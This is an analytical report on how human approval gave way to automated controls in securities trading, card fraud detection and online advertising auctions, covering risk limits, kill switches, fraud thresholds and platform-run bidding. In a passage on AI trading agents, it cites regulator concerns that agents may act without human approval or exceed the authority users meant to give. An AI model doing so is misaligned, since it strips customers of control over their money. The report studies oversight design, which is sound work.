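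Two teams were supposed to monitor such trades as they happened. One was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Staff on that desk were phoning colleagues and reading the news to find out why the market had fallen. The other team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an email at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation, and followed up four hours later. The trader found the error only while checking the risk system to see whether a junior colleague had recorded another trade correctly.

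### What a person could have stopped

| Accident | Human decision beforehand | Time from first faulty or large order to its end | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2010 | A fund company chose to sell and set the algorithm's rate | About 13 minutes to the pause in futures | An automatic five-second pause |
| Knight Capital | Staff installed the code without a second check | About 45 minutes | Knight stopped sending orders |
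| Citigroup | A trader overrode warnings and confirmed the order | About 14 minutes | The trader cancelled the order |

In the first two cases, machines traded faster than people could work out what was happening. At Citigroup, by contrast, the software had sent nothing to the market when the warnings appeared, and the trader could have taken ten minutes to read them. The per-action approval failed because the trader expected to see a 58-million-dollar sale and had just seen a number that seemed to confirm it.

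The FCA criticised Citigroup for letting traders override warnings they had not scrolled through. Compulsory scrolling might have helped a little, but 711 warnings fill 40 screens of 18 lines, and a trader in a hurry can scroll through them without reading. Both regulators gave more weight to the lack of a hard block on the value of a whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The same limit in London would have rejected the order whether or not the trader read the warnings.

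### Limits before the order

The main US control on automated orders is the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It requires brokers to have controls designed to stop orders with plainly wrong prices or sizes, apparent duplicates, and orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit.

In simplified form, suppose an order is for $q$ shares at price $p$, and the broker's existing exposure, including orders not yet filled, is $E$. The order goes ahead only if

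$$q \times p \le L \quad \text{and} \quad E + q \times p \le C$$

where $L$ is the largest order allowed and $C$ is the largest total exposure. With $L$ at $1 million and $C$ at $50 million, a faulty program that keeps buying in orders of $100,000 can place 500 of them before the second condition stops it. A person chose $L$ and $C$ in advance, and nobody looks at the 500 orders.

Knight was already subject to this rule. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to the router. If the positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million within the first second. Another part of Knight had software that shut down certain trading strategies when their losses grew too large.

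The rule also requires a broker's chief executive to certify the controls every year. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that confirmed only that the firm had "processes" to comply, because of a drafting error he did not notice. Neither the certificate nor the limit Knight had on paper stopped any orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, the first under the rule.

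The EU's MiFID II directive, which has applied since 2018, defines algorithmic trading partly by its "limited or no human intervention" and requires firms to set trading limits and to test and monitor their systems. Its detailed standards, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, require a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders. Firms must test an algorithm away from the live market and then introduce it cautiously, with limits on such things as the number of orders. A person designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm or substantial change. This approval covers the program rather than its individual orders, which may number in the millions.

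Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU, and the PRA fined Citigroup partly for breaking them. A kill switch would have been most useful at Knight, where staff knew something was wrong but not what. At Citigroup, a switch would not have helped for the first several minutes, because nobody had recognised the problem. Once the trader noticed it, he or she still needed several attempts over about three minutes to cancel the order.

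Preset limits can also go out of date. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, Citigroup raised from 5% to 15% the price movement that would suspend an order. It did not review the new setting until after the 2022 error, long after the emergency had passed. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the faulty orders. Citigroup restored the 5% setting four days after the accident. It also added the $4 billion limit on baskets and cut the limit for a single share from $2 billion to $250 million, but did not add a second person to approve each order.

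### Halts for everyone

A broker's limits apply only to its own orders, but the fall in stock prices in May 2010 involved many firms, most of them trading as they had intended. Trading halts address this kind of fall by stopping trading for every firm.

Market-wide halts date from 1988, the year after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in a day. Connault notes in *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* that exchanges used them only once before 2020, in October 1997. They did not stop the flash crash because the rules then required a halt after 2:30 p.m. only if the Dow had fallen by 20%, and it fell at most about 9% that day. Regulators later approved lower thresholds. Mondaq's *Market Disruption and US Exchange Developments* explains that trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the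 day.

The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges prepared with industry advisers, concluded that the halts had worked as intended. The exchanges were judging their own mechanism, and nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without it. Still, a 15-minute halt, unlike a five-second one, gives people time to read the news and change their instructions.

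For single shares, exchanges introduced temporary pauses in 2010 and then a more refined system called limit up-limit down. The SEC approved it as a pilot in 2012 and later made it permanent (SEC, 2019). It sets a moving band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is normally 5% either way, so if the average is $40, nobody may trade below $38 or above $42. If the best offer falls to $38 and stays there for 15 seconds, all exchanges stop trading the share for five minutes, and its main exchange then reopens it with an auction.

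Prices trigger both kinds of halt, and no one judges whether a particular order is sensible. The halts stop trading on all exchanges at once, unlike the NYSE's slow mode in 2010, which sent impatient traders to its rivals. A firm therefore loses no business to a faster competitor by stopping, which removes one of the pressures against human review.

Frequent halts also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, limit up-limit down paused trading nearly 1,300 times in fewer than 500 shares and funds. Traders who normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds could not do so reliably while trading in the fund or those shares kept stopping and starting. Exchanges later changed how they reopened trading and set the price bands. The episode is a reason to design halts carefully, but it is weak evidence for returning to approval of each order, because staff would have been even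 less able to keep up.

### AI agents that place trades

The market access rule covers trades that brokers make for themselves or for customers, as well as trades that customers direct themselves through a broker. The broker must therefore apply the same limits to an order whether a person, an ordinary algorithm or an AI agent produced it. But these limits are designed to catch orders that are too large, badly priced or repeated. If an agent misunderstands a request and sells a customer's entire retirement savings of $80,000 at the market price, the order may pass every limit.

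FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator and NASD's successor, included two risks from AI agents in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, among others: agents may act without human validation and approval, and they may exceed the authority the user meant to give them. FINRA suggests that firms consider where to put a "human in the loop", how to track what agents do and how to restrict their behaviour. The report creates no new legal duties and leaves firms to decide which actions need a person's approval.

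An older rule, FINRA's Rule 3260, is stricter about brokers who choose trades on a customer's behalf. The customer must authorise this discretion in writing before the broker uses it, and someone at the firm must promptly approve each discretionary order in writing. The customer gives permission once, for the whole arrangement. The firm can approve an order after it has gone to the market, so its review can catch misconduct but cannot be relied on to prevent a bad trade. The rule also fits poorly when customers connect an agent to their accounts themselves, because the broker then exercises no discretion.

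Some brokers already let AI assistants place orders in customers' accounts. In 2025 Alpaca, a US broker for people who trade through their own software, released a connector for this purpose. Alpaca warns in the documentation that the connector can make real trades and urges customers to review the assistant's proposals carefully. Whether the customer must approve each order depends largely on the AI application's settings. Even if the assistant asks every time, the customer may approve its requests without reviewing them carefully.

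## Payment fraud since 1992: from the analyst's queue to the automatic decline

When a customer pays by card, the bank that issued the card has a few seconds to approve or decline the payment. Shop assistants used to telephone for this permission, as Horan (2014) recalls in *Evolution of Fraud Analytics*. Computers now handle the request from start to finish:

1. The shop's terminal sends the amount, the card details and the type of shop to the shop's bank.
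2. The shop's bank forwards the request through a card network, such as Visa, to the issuer.
3. The issuer's computer checks that the account is open and has enough money or credit.
4. Fraud software compares the payment with the customer's past spending and calculates a score.
5. If the score is above the issuer's threshold, the computer declines the payment. Otherwise it approves it, provided the other checks raised no problem.
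6. The answer travels back to the terminal. The money itself moves later.

In the fourth step, Falcon, a widely used fraud program, scores a payment within 50 milliseconds of the card swipe, according to the business school Drexel LeBow. An analyst who needed even one minute would hold up everyone in line at the checkout.

### Falcon

HNC Software, a San Diego company, introduced Falcon in September 1992, when banks were losing money to counterfeit cards. Banks usually closed an account once the customer reported a card lost or stolen, but a customer whose card had been copied still had it and noticed nothing. Rules that compared a few figures with fixed limits missed more complicated patterns. Falcon used a neural network, a statistical model that learns from past examples, to estimate how likely each payment was to be fraudulent.

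The scores were partly advice. FICO, which now owns Falcon, writes in *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* that one reason for developing them was to help analysts act on the most likely frauds. HNC's patent, *Fraud detection using predictive modeling* by Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues, was filed in the month Falcon launched and describes the analyst's screens. They show a list of accounts above a cutoff score, the reasons for each score and six months of the customer's payments. Another screen gives the customer's telephone numbers and the best time to call. The analyst decides what to do and ticks boxes to record the decision.

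The same patent describes three ways of running the software:

- **Batch:** The system scores the day's payments in the evening and flags suspicious accounts, which blocks their future payments.
- **Semi-real-time:** The system scores each payment immediately after approving it, so at most one high-scoring payment gets through.
- **Real-time:** The system scores the payment before approval and can decline it.

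Suppose a thief makes five purchases of 200 dollars in a day, and the first scores above the threshold. The bank loses 1,000 dollars in batch mode, 200 in semi-real-time mode and nothing in real-time mode. In all three modes, the system can block the account or the payment without an analyst's consent. Slow computers were the main obstacle to real-time scoring, and HNC's design kept all of a customer's data in a single record to save lookup time.

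The patent shows that HNC had designed the automatic decline by 1992, but not that any bank was using it. By May 1999 most card processors were getting "Falcon's OK" before they authorised a charge, according to the news article *EFalcon Preys on Credit Fraud* (1999). Scoring had therefore become part of authorisation by then, although some banks may have responded to a high score with a telephone call instead of a decline. When HNC released a version prepared for the year 2000, American Banker's *Card Briefs* reported that 16 of the world's 25 largest credit card issuers were using Falcon.

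Falcon is an imperfect example of an advisory system coming to act on its own, because HNC designed the analyst's queue and the automatic decline together. Banks could adopt the automatic decline as their computers became fast enough.

### One million payments and two thresholds

In an invented example, an issuer handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is fraudulent. Scores run from 0 to 999. An analyst who takes five minutes to review a payment can review 90 in a seven-and-a-half-hour day.

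| | Threshold of 900 | Threshold of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments above the threshold | 2,500 | 10,750 |
| Frauds among them | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 750 of 1,000 (75%) |
| Good payments among them | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Analysts needed to review them all | 28 | 120 |

Lowering the threshold catches 250 more frauds but also flags 8,000 more legitimate payments, or 32 for every extra fraud. If the issuer automatically declines every payment above the threshold, it needs none of these analysts, but at a threshold of 700 it also refuses 10,000 legitimate payments a day.

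The issuer could instead decline payments scoring above 900 and approve those between 700 and 900, leaving analysts to check them afterwards. The analysts could not stop the first payment, but they could telephone the customer and block the card before the next one. Checking the 8,250 cases a day would take 92 analysts. At 60 dollars an hour, the rate used in the earlier break-even calculation, they would cost about 41,000 dollars a day. If catching a fraud at this stage saves 200 dollars, they must catch more than four in five of the 250 frauds in each day's queue to cover their cost.

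A model that raises fewer false alarms lets a card issuer refuse fewer good customers, or lower its threshold and catch more fraud. Drexel LeBow reports that an addition to Falcon increased the value of fraud detected in real time by 18% at one large US debit card issuer and reduced the ratio of false alarms by 11%.

### Online shops still review orders by hand

An online shop has more time than the card issuer to check for fraud, because it can hold an order for a few hours after the issuer approves the payment. It also has a reason to check, since it often bears the loss if the real cardholder later disputes the charge.

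The longest record of these checks comes from a survey that CyberSource, a payments company now owned by Visa, ran for many years. Its 25th edition was Visa's *2024 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2024). The Merchant Risk Council, a trade association, now presents the survey with Visa Acceptance Solutions and Verifi, which commission it. Visa's *Fraud and risk* identifies both as Visa companies. They sell services for handling payments and fraud, so they stand to gain if merchants decide that human review costs too much. For the newest edition, Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), a research firm surveyed 1,278 respondents in 37 countries in November and December 2025.

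Published figures from the survey are easy to misread, because some cover only the merchants that review orders. Security Magazine reported that 72% of North American merchants reviewed orders by hand in 2010, and that these merchants reviewed 24% of their orders. Multiplying the two gives 17% of orders across all merchants, the same share reported in Dark Reading's *Visa eCommerce Fraud Report A Mixed Bag*. Figures marked "about" in the table below come from the same multiplication. The table's other figures before 2024 come from Wholesale Central's *Fighting Payment Fraud* (2009), MarketingProfs, Digital Commerce 360 and Chain Store Age's *Survey* (2016).

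| Year | Region | Orders reviewed by merchants that review | Orders reviewed across all merchants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | North America | 32% | 22% |
| 2010 | North America | 24% | 17% |
| 2011 | North America | 27% | about 20% |
| 2012 | North America | 25% | about 18% |
| 2016 | North America | 29% | about 24% |
| 2024 | Worldwide | – | 25% |
| 2026 | Worldwide | – | 21% |

The share of orders that people review has not declined over the long term. It has fallen since 2024, but the 2026 edition also changed its mix of countries, with more merchants from Europe and Latin America. Because online sales grew so much over the period, a steady share means people probably review far more orders than they did in 2008.

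Reviewers accept most of the orders they see. They accepted 75% in 2011 and roughly 85% in 2015, according to Visa's *CyberSource Brings Real-Time Fraud Analytics to Merchants*. Visa's *2017 Online Fraud Report* put the share at 89% in the United States and Canada but only 57% in Latin America. In the 2026 edition, merchants declined 18% of reviewed orders, so they accepted about 82%. If a merchant's software had rejected every order it sent for review, the merchant would have lost all the sales that reviewers accepted, though a merchant could also conclude from the high acceptance rates that most reviews are a waste of time.

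Reviewers also let some fraud through. In CyberSource's *2011 Online Merchants Made Most Progress Against Fraud in 13 Years*, 6% of the orders accepted after review proved fraudulent, ten times the rate for orders overall. Of every 100 orders they reviewed, reviewers rejected 25 and accepted 75, including four or five that were fraudulent. They therefore missed about 15% of the fraud they reviewed if all 25 rejected orders were fraudulent, and a larger share if some were legitimate.

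Cost is the main pressure on this work. Digital Commerce 360 reported an average of five minutes per review in 2012, and 15 minutes at small merchants. At $60 an hour, a five-minute review costs $5, the entire profit on a $50 order with a 10% margin. In the 2026 edition, 29% of merchants named low operating costs as their top priority in managing fraud, up from 10% two years earlier. Just over half expected spending on fraud staff to stay flat or fall.

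The time available to decide on an order also matters. Members of the Merchant Risk Council screen 83% of their orders digitally, compared with 52% at other large merchants. They are also more likely to sell digital goods, which customers expect to receive at once. The two groups differ in other ways, including location, so the type of goods may explain only part of the gap.

### Ten seconds in the European Union

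Bank transfers used to leave more time, because banks collected them in batches and sent them at set hours. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Instant Payments Regulation, requires the recipient's bank to make the money from an instant euro transfer available within ten seconds of the sender's bank receiving the order, at any hour of any day. Banks in the euro area had to be able to receive such transfers by 9 January 2025 and send them by 9 October 2025.

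The ten-second limit on instant transfers left bank staff no time to review possible sanctions matches. Banks may not move money for people whose assets the EU has frozen, so many banks checked the names on every transfer against the sanctions list. The checks flagged a very large number of transfers, most of which turned out to involve somebody who wasn't on the list. When an ordinary transfer was flagged, staff could investigate the match, but banks rejected flagged instant transfers automatically.

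The regulation moved the sanctions check out of the payment process. Banks must compare their own customers with the sanctions list at least once a day, and immediately whenever the EU changes it. They may not repeat that check during an instant transfer. If a customer who shares a name with a sanctioned person makes 20 transfers a month, checking each transfer could produce 20 alerts, each of which staff would have ten seconds to resolve. Staff can now investigate the customer once, between payments, and record the result.

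This solution works because sanctions checks concern a person, whose status rarely changes from one payment to the next. Fraud checks are harder to move away from individual payments, since an honest customer can send a disastrous one. The change also applies only to EU asset freezes. The law firm HFW notes that it does not cover trade sanctions or US or British sanctions, so banks may still screen individual payments for those.

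The regulation also created a new advisory system. Before a customer authorises a transfer, the bank must check whether the recipient's name matches the account number and warn the customer if it doesn't. The check must not prevent the customer from going ahead. The warning comes before the ten seconds begin, so the customer can take as long as they like to consider it.

If the bank does the check correctly, it is not liable when the customer ignores the warning and pays the wrong person. If the bank fails to check and the money goes to the wrong person as a result, it must refund the customer.

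The arrangement relies on a person reading the warning. In the 2026 merchant survey, 19% of merchants already had both a plan and the technology to accept payments that AI assistants start for customers. If an assistant also handles bank transfers, its developer will have to decide whether it passes the warning on to the customer.

### Four business days in Britain

Britain normally requires transfers to arrive by the end of the next business day, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC opinion*, and many arrive within seconds. Since 30 October 2024, banks have been allowed to hold a transfer until the end of the fourth business day if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. The rule targets authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks the victim into sending money.

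The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) sets out the conditions for delaying a payment. The bank must establish its grounds for suspicion by the end of the business day after it receives the order, and it is not enough that the payment is unusual. The bank may use the delay only to contact the customer or others who can help, such as the police or the recipient's bank. It must release the money as soon as it is satisfied, and pay any interest or charges that the delay causes the customer. The FCA also thinks banks will probably need staff whom customers can reach by phone or in a branch.

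Staff can investigate only the transfers that software flags. Figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, imply that about 1 in 10,000 transfers through Britain's Faster Payments system in 2021 was this kind of scam. At that rate, a bank sending a million Faster Payments transfers a day would send about 100 scams. The longer window helps staff examine the transfers that the software stops, but not the scams it lets through.

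British banks also have a financial reason to investigate, because since 7 October 2024 they have had to reimburse most victims of these scams. The government introduced the delay partly to support that rule. In the first ten months, victims got back 88% of the money lost to scams the rule covers, according to the FCA and the Payment Systems Regulator.

It is hard to tell how much the delay itself has helped. The FCA published its guidance less than a month after the power took effect, so the guidance could not report how banks had used the power. The FCA asked banks to record the reason for each delay, its length and whether the payment went ahead. It planned to collect data from firms before proposing permanent monitoring.

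Victims made 126,000 scam claims between October 2024 and June 2025, about 15% fewer than in the same months a year earlier. But the reimbursement rule and the delay started in the same month, so the fall can't be credited to either one. The PSR commissioned an independent review of its policies on these scams, with a final report due by the third quarter of 2026.

More time may not be enough when the victim trusts the criminal. The FCA reviewed how banks handled romance fraud, in which criminals pretend to be in love with their victims. Plenitude Consulting's *FCA Publishes Findings on Banks’ Response to Romance Fraud* (2025) reports that 42% of victims hid the real reason for the payment when their bank asked. Staff also often failed to question customers' explanations. Some firms told the FCA that a victim whose bank refuses a payment may send it through another bank, and they wanted to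 use the delay to talk the customer out of it, which the final guidance allows.

Delays also affect honest customers. Firms that start bank payments on behalf of shoppers warned the FCA that a shop might assume a delayed payment had failed and keep the goods, and the money would then arrive days later.

### The work that people keep

Much of the remaining human work happens after the payment or separately from it. Analysts call customers about suspicious spending and decide whether to block a card. Merchants gather evidence for disputes, many of which involve customers who made the purchase themselves and then deny it. The 2026 edition of the merchant survey puts the average cost of resolving such a dispute at 82 dollars. For orders that have not yet shipped, CyberSource's *2017 North America Online Fraud Benchmark Report* (2017) recommends saving human review for "only the most ambiguous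 orders".

People also set the thresholds. In the invented example, a manager who lowers the automatic decline threshold from 900 to 700 changes the outcome of 8,250 payments a day without looking at any of them. Some countries limit automated decisions about who can get credit, but banks routinely let software decline individual card payments.

HNC's patent also described automating part of the model's maintenance. The system would track how much fraud it caught and how many false alarms it raised. If its performance fell too far, it could either alert the user that the model needed rebuilding or start rebuilding it automatically.

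## Advertising auctions since 1998: from suggested bids to bids set by the platform

Search engines sell the advertising space beside their results by auction. GoTo.com, which opened in 1998 and later became Overture and then part of Yahoo, let advertisers bid on a search term such as "Hawaii" and charged them for each click on their link. The highest bidder's link appeared first, and each advertiser paid what it had bid, as in a first-price auction. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) dates the design to 1997.

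A bid stayed in force until the advertiser changed it, so nobody had to be present when a search took place. A small business could set its bids in the morning and get on with other work. But its competitors could change their bids at any time, and the auction gave them an incentive to do so.

### Bid cycles

Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, describe two advertisers competing for one search term. A click is worth $0.60 to the first and $0.80 to the second:

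1. The first advertiser bids $0.60, and the second takes the top place with $0.61.
2. The first can't profitably bid more, so it drops to the minimum of $0.05. It keeps second place and pays much less.
3. The second now needs only $0.06 to stay on top, and lowers its bid too.
4. They outbid each other a cent at a time until the second reaches $0.61 again, and the first drops back to $0.05.

Each climb takes more than 50 bids. Two people each revising their bid once a day would need nearly a month, while two programs each revising once a minute would need about half an hour.

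Overture supplied such a program. The advertiser entered the most it would pay for a click, and the software raised the bid in steps of a cent to win the best position available. If the advertiser was paying $0.80 for first place and the next bid was $0.60, the software cut the bid to $0.61 to save money. Edelman and Ostrovsky found the resulting sawtooth pattern for most search terms in bids from Overture's top 1,000 markets from June 2002 to June 2003.

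Edelman and Ostrovsky also found signs that slower bidders lost out to faster ones. In spring 2005 they recorded the top advertisement for ten search terms about every seven minutes. In a two-day extract for "arthritis" on Google, one advertiser held first place about 98% of the time. A rival took first place seven times, but each time it had lost the spot by the next check, and it often needed hours to respond. Edelman and Ostrovsky think the first advertiser probably used a fast robot and the second a slow one or a person, although they couldn't see the bids.

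A person bidding against a fast robot also has a reason to bid low. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, a click is worth $10 to an advertiser with a robot and $4 to one who changes bids by hand once a day. A third advertiser bids $2. The person gets second place with a bid of either $2.01 or $3.50, because the robot responds by bidding one cent more, but the higher bid costs the person an extra $1.49 per click until the next day. The search engine therefore earns about $2 a click, even though the advertiser with the robot would pay up to $10.

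Google's pay-per-click auction of February 2002 removed part of the problem by charging each advertiser just enough to keep its position. Someone who bid $0.80 against a rival's $0.60 paid $0.61 without having to lower the bid. (Google also adjusts bids for ad quality, which this example leaves out.) Overture adopted a similar second-price auction. Yet in 2005 the top advertiser still typically changed after about 14 minutes on both search engines, and *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising* later concluded that cycles can arise under either design.

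Yahoo restricted how often software could change a bid but let people who bid by hand make unlimited changes. Edelman and Ostrovsky considered limiting everyone to a few changes a day, which would have helped hand bidders more. They doubted that this would end strategic bidding, and warned that it might stop advertisers from responding to real changes in their business or make collusion easier.

### A tenth of a second

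Display advertisements, such as the banners on news sites, began moving to a faster kind of auction in about 2009. In real-time bidding, an exchange asks for new bids every time a page loads. It sends bidders' computers a bid request that describes the page, the advertising space, the visitor's device and often something about the visitor's earlier browsing. The computers have roughly a tenth of a second to reply with a price. The exchange ignores late replies and picks a winner, whose advertisement appears with the rest of the page.

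If a sale earns the advertiser $v$ and showing the advertisement raises the chance of a sale by $p$, the most it should bid is

$$p \times v$$

If a sale brings $40 in profit and the chance $p$ that a visitor buys is 1 in 10,000, the ad space is worth 0.4 cents to the advertiser. A person can choose the budget, the highest acceptable price and the websites to avoid, but only a computer can estimate $p$ for one visitor before the auction closes. Hiring more staff would not change that. In search advertising, people who reacted slowly got worse results but could still take part. On an exchange, a person who tries to decide each bid misses the auction.

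### Google's bidding tools

At first, Google only gave advice on bids. By 2006 an advertiser could enter a search term and a possible bid, and Google would estimate the ad's position and cost per click. The advertiser then chose the bid. Yahoo let advertisers see their competitors' bids, but Google did not, so Google's customers relied more on its estimates.

Many advertisers lacked the time to use such advice properly. According to an undated Google guide to automated bidding, people who bid by hand may revise only some of their search terms in each round. A shop that spent one minute on each of 5,000 terms would need 83 hours, or about two working weeks, to revise them all once.

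In September 2007, Google's *New CPA bidding product available* introduced Conversion Optimizer, an optional tool that set bids for advertisers. The advertiser named the most it would pay for a "conversion", meaning a sale or another result it wanted, and Google chose a bid for each auction. To use the tool, an advertiser had to let Google track its conversions and to have had at least 300 in the past 30 days. The advertiser still paid for clicks, so if fewer of them led to conversions than Google had predicted, the advertiser bore the extra cost.

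The owner of Bingo Card Creator, a small business, used the tool to replace a "very stressful" daily session with a weekly one that he could skip. Google (2008) published his testimonial to advertise the product, but his relief is believable. When he skipped the weekly session, the tool was no longer running under his supervision.

Enhanced CPC, which followed in August 2010, was for advertisers who still set their own bids. Google's *Increase ROI & Conversions with Enhanced CPC* (2010) gives the example of Jeff, who sells model aeroplane kits and bids $0.30 a click. If he ticks a box, Google may bid $0.32 when a search looks promising and $0.20 when it does not. Google capped the increase at 30%, so he would pay at most $0.39. It removed that cap in May 2017, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AdWords Has Removed The CPC Bid Cap On Enhanced CPC* (2017), so the bid Jeff entered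 no longer set a firm limit on what he paid.

In July 2016 Google began calling its conversion-based bidding Smart Bidding. Google's *Get more powerful bid automation with new DoubleClick Search Smart Bidding* (2016) claimed that the system could use "millions of signals" to choose a bid. With one version, Maximize Conversions, the advertiser sets a budget and Google chooses the bid in every auction. Tools that revise bids a few times a day can't match this, because they must choose bids before knowing who will search. So advertisers had a good reason to let Google bid for them, even if they would have preferred an independent program.

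Advertisers who let the platform set their bids gave up a way of checking how it did so. *Incentive Mechanism Design for ROI-constrained Auto-bidding* (2020) calls automated bidding "totally a black box" for the advertiser, who enters a goal and gets back totals for spending and conversions.

Performance Max, which Google opened to all advertisers in November 2021, extended automation beyond the bid. The advertiser supplies a goal, a budget, text and pictures. Google decides how to combine the text and pictures, how much to bid, who sees the advertisement and where it appears, including in search results, on YouTube and in Gmail. In 2022 Google automatically moved two older kinds of campaign, Smart Shopping and Local, into Performance Max. Advertisers could at first see little of how Performance Max divided their money between search, YouTube and the other places, and Google added a fuller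 breakdown in 2025.

### Recommendations applied unless refused

Google also began to run its suggested advertisements automatically. In an e-mail to advertisers, reproduced in Beanstalk's *Google To Auto-Generate AdWords Ads For You*, Google said that after 29 April 2018 it might write new versions of their advertisements. Advertisers would have 14 days to review each version, which would then run unless they removed it. According to Clix Marketing's *How To Opt Out Of AdWords Ad Suggestions*, this setting was on by default for new accounts.

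The two-week deadline gives a person plenty of time to read a few lines of text, but an agency with 200 clients and three suggestions for each would have 600 to check, and any it missed would run in a client's name. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Advertising Automated & Auto-Applied Ad Suggestions* (2021) reported that Microsoft's advertising business adopted the same 14-day rule in March 2021.

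In January 2019 Google applied this approach to whole accounts, telling some advertisers that its staff would take over their campaigns unless they opted out. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Poaching Advertiser Clients Again But Now Requiring Opt Out* (2019) objected that some of these advertisers were already paying an agency to manage their campaigns.

Google argues that applying recommendations automatically saves time and helps advertisers move money quickly to better opportunities. Google's *Making it easier to manage automatically applied recommendations* (2022) acknowledged that advertisers wanted more flexibility and introduced a page where they could choose which kinds of recommendations to accept. This let them set a policy in advance, much as people do in real-time bidding.

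In September 2020 Google cut back the report that showed advertisers which searches had led to clicks on their ads. The report helped them spot searches that didn't fit what they sold. In Practical Ecommerce's example, a shop that bids on "brown coffee tables" may also appear when somebody searches for "inexpensive brown coffee tables". A shop that sells expensive tables would want to know that, since it pays for those clicks.

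Google stopped showing advertisers the searches that too few people had made, even when the advertiser had paid for a click. Seer Interactive (2020), a marketing agency, found that the change hid the search terms behind 28% of paid search budgets. Advertisers started a petition asking to opt out. Google said the change protected privacy, since an unusual search might identify the person who made it. After complaints, Google restored some of the data (*Improving the search terms report while maintaining user privacy*, 2021). The privacy concern is reasonable, but the change left advertisers less able to check how Google matched their ads to searches, just as it was taking over more of their decisions.

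### When the adviser sells the clicks

Google advises advertisers on how much to bid and also receives the money they spend. When it launched Conversion Optimizer, it recommended a maximum cost per conversion to each advertiser. Google (2008) suggested starting with that figure and warned that a lower one would probably bring less traffic, which was true but also in Google's interest to say.

A change in May 2010 shows how the interests of the two can diverge without any dishonesty. Google's *Target CPA Bidding* (2010) let advertisers set the average amount they wanted to pay for a conversion instead of the maximum. *Platform Competition in the Autobidding World* (2024) models this kind of bidding. The advertiser submits a target $T$, and the software bids

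$$\mu \times v(q)$$

on each search $q$, where $v(q)$ is the value the advertiser can expect from it. The software chooses the multiplier $\mu$ to win as much value as possible while keeping the average cost within $T$. It can therefore pay more than $T$ for some sales if others are cheap.

In an invented example, a shop makes $50 on each sale before advertising costs. It can get ten sales for $30 each in advertising, and another five for $80 each.

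| | Maximum of $50 per sale | Average of $50 per sale |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10 | 15 |
| Paid to the platform | $300 | $700 |
| Shop's profit after advertising | $200 | $50 |

With the average target, the shop pays about $47 per sale, so the software has met it. But the last five sales lose $30 each, and the platform's income has more than doubled. A lower target would prevent the loss, though to choose one the shop needs to know what the extra sales cost, which an average doesn't show.

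The platform also runs the auction that determines the prices. In August 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. The court found that Google had "profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level" for text advertisements, as quoted in the Justice Department's slides, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*. It also found that advertisers were getting less information about searches and could no longer opt out of Google's broader keyword matching. A Google vice-president had testified that the company had "pricing knobs" that could affect what advertisers paid.

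According to the ruling, as quoted by AdExchanger, Google raised prices through "barely perceptible and rarely announced tweaks" to its auctions. PPC Land, a trade publication, adds that Google raised them in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary price fluctuations.

These findings concern the auction and don't prove that automated bidding made advertisers worse off. But automation may make a price rise harder to notice. An advertiser who caps bids at $2 by hand will stop winning clicks once they cost more. If the software instead spends a fixed budget of $1,000, a rise from $2.00 to $2.50 a click cuts clicks from 500 to 400. The advertiser sees fewer sales, which could have many other causes.

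The court found that Google could raise prices without fear of losing advertisers, so Google has less reason than an ordinary seller to worry that bad advice will drive customers away. In 2025 the court ordered Google to disclose material changes to its auctions, to stop it from raising prices by "secretly fine-tuning" them, as The Current reported. But it did not require Google to give advertisers detailed data on individual searches, or to restore the option of bidding only on exact matches, because the plaintiffs had not shown that these measures would increase competition.

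On the New York Stock Exchange, specialists had resisted automation because they profited from delay. Google had the opposite incentive, since software that spends an advertiser's budget without waiting for approval brings in money sooner. Advertisers could also gain, as Bingo Card Creator apparently did. But there is little independent evidence of how often they do, and the sellers' own figures are a poor substitute. For example, Google promoted Maximize Conversions by citing a decking company whose conversions rose by 73%, but one selected customer's result is weak evidence of how others fared.

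### Meta's Advantage+

Advantage+ is the name Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gives to automated settings that choose an advertisement's audience, placement, budget and appearance. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) dates the brand to March 2022 and the first shopping campaigns to that August. Meta introduced the product partly because a change Apple made to iPhones in 2021 removed much of the data Meta had used to connect advertisements with purchases. Meta could estimate the missing connections with statistical models that no single advertiser had enough data to build.

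The advertiser still supplies an objective, a budget, a country and some material. It can also describe the customers it wants, but Advantage+ treats most of that description as a suggestion. Only location and minimum age remain firm limits. This largely reverses the earlier arrangement, in which the software made suggestions and the advertiser decided.

Meta classifies a campaign as Advantage+ only if its budget, audience and placement settings are all sufficiently automated. If an advertiser excludes even one placement, such as Messenger, the whole campaign loses Advantage+ status. In January 2025 Meta also removed the option to exclude people by detailed interests, saying that campaigns performed 22% better without it.

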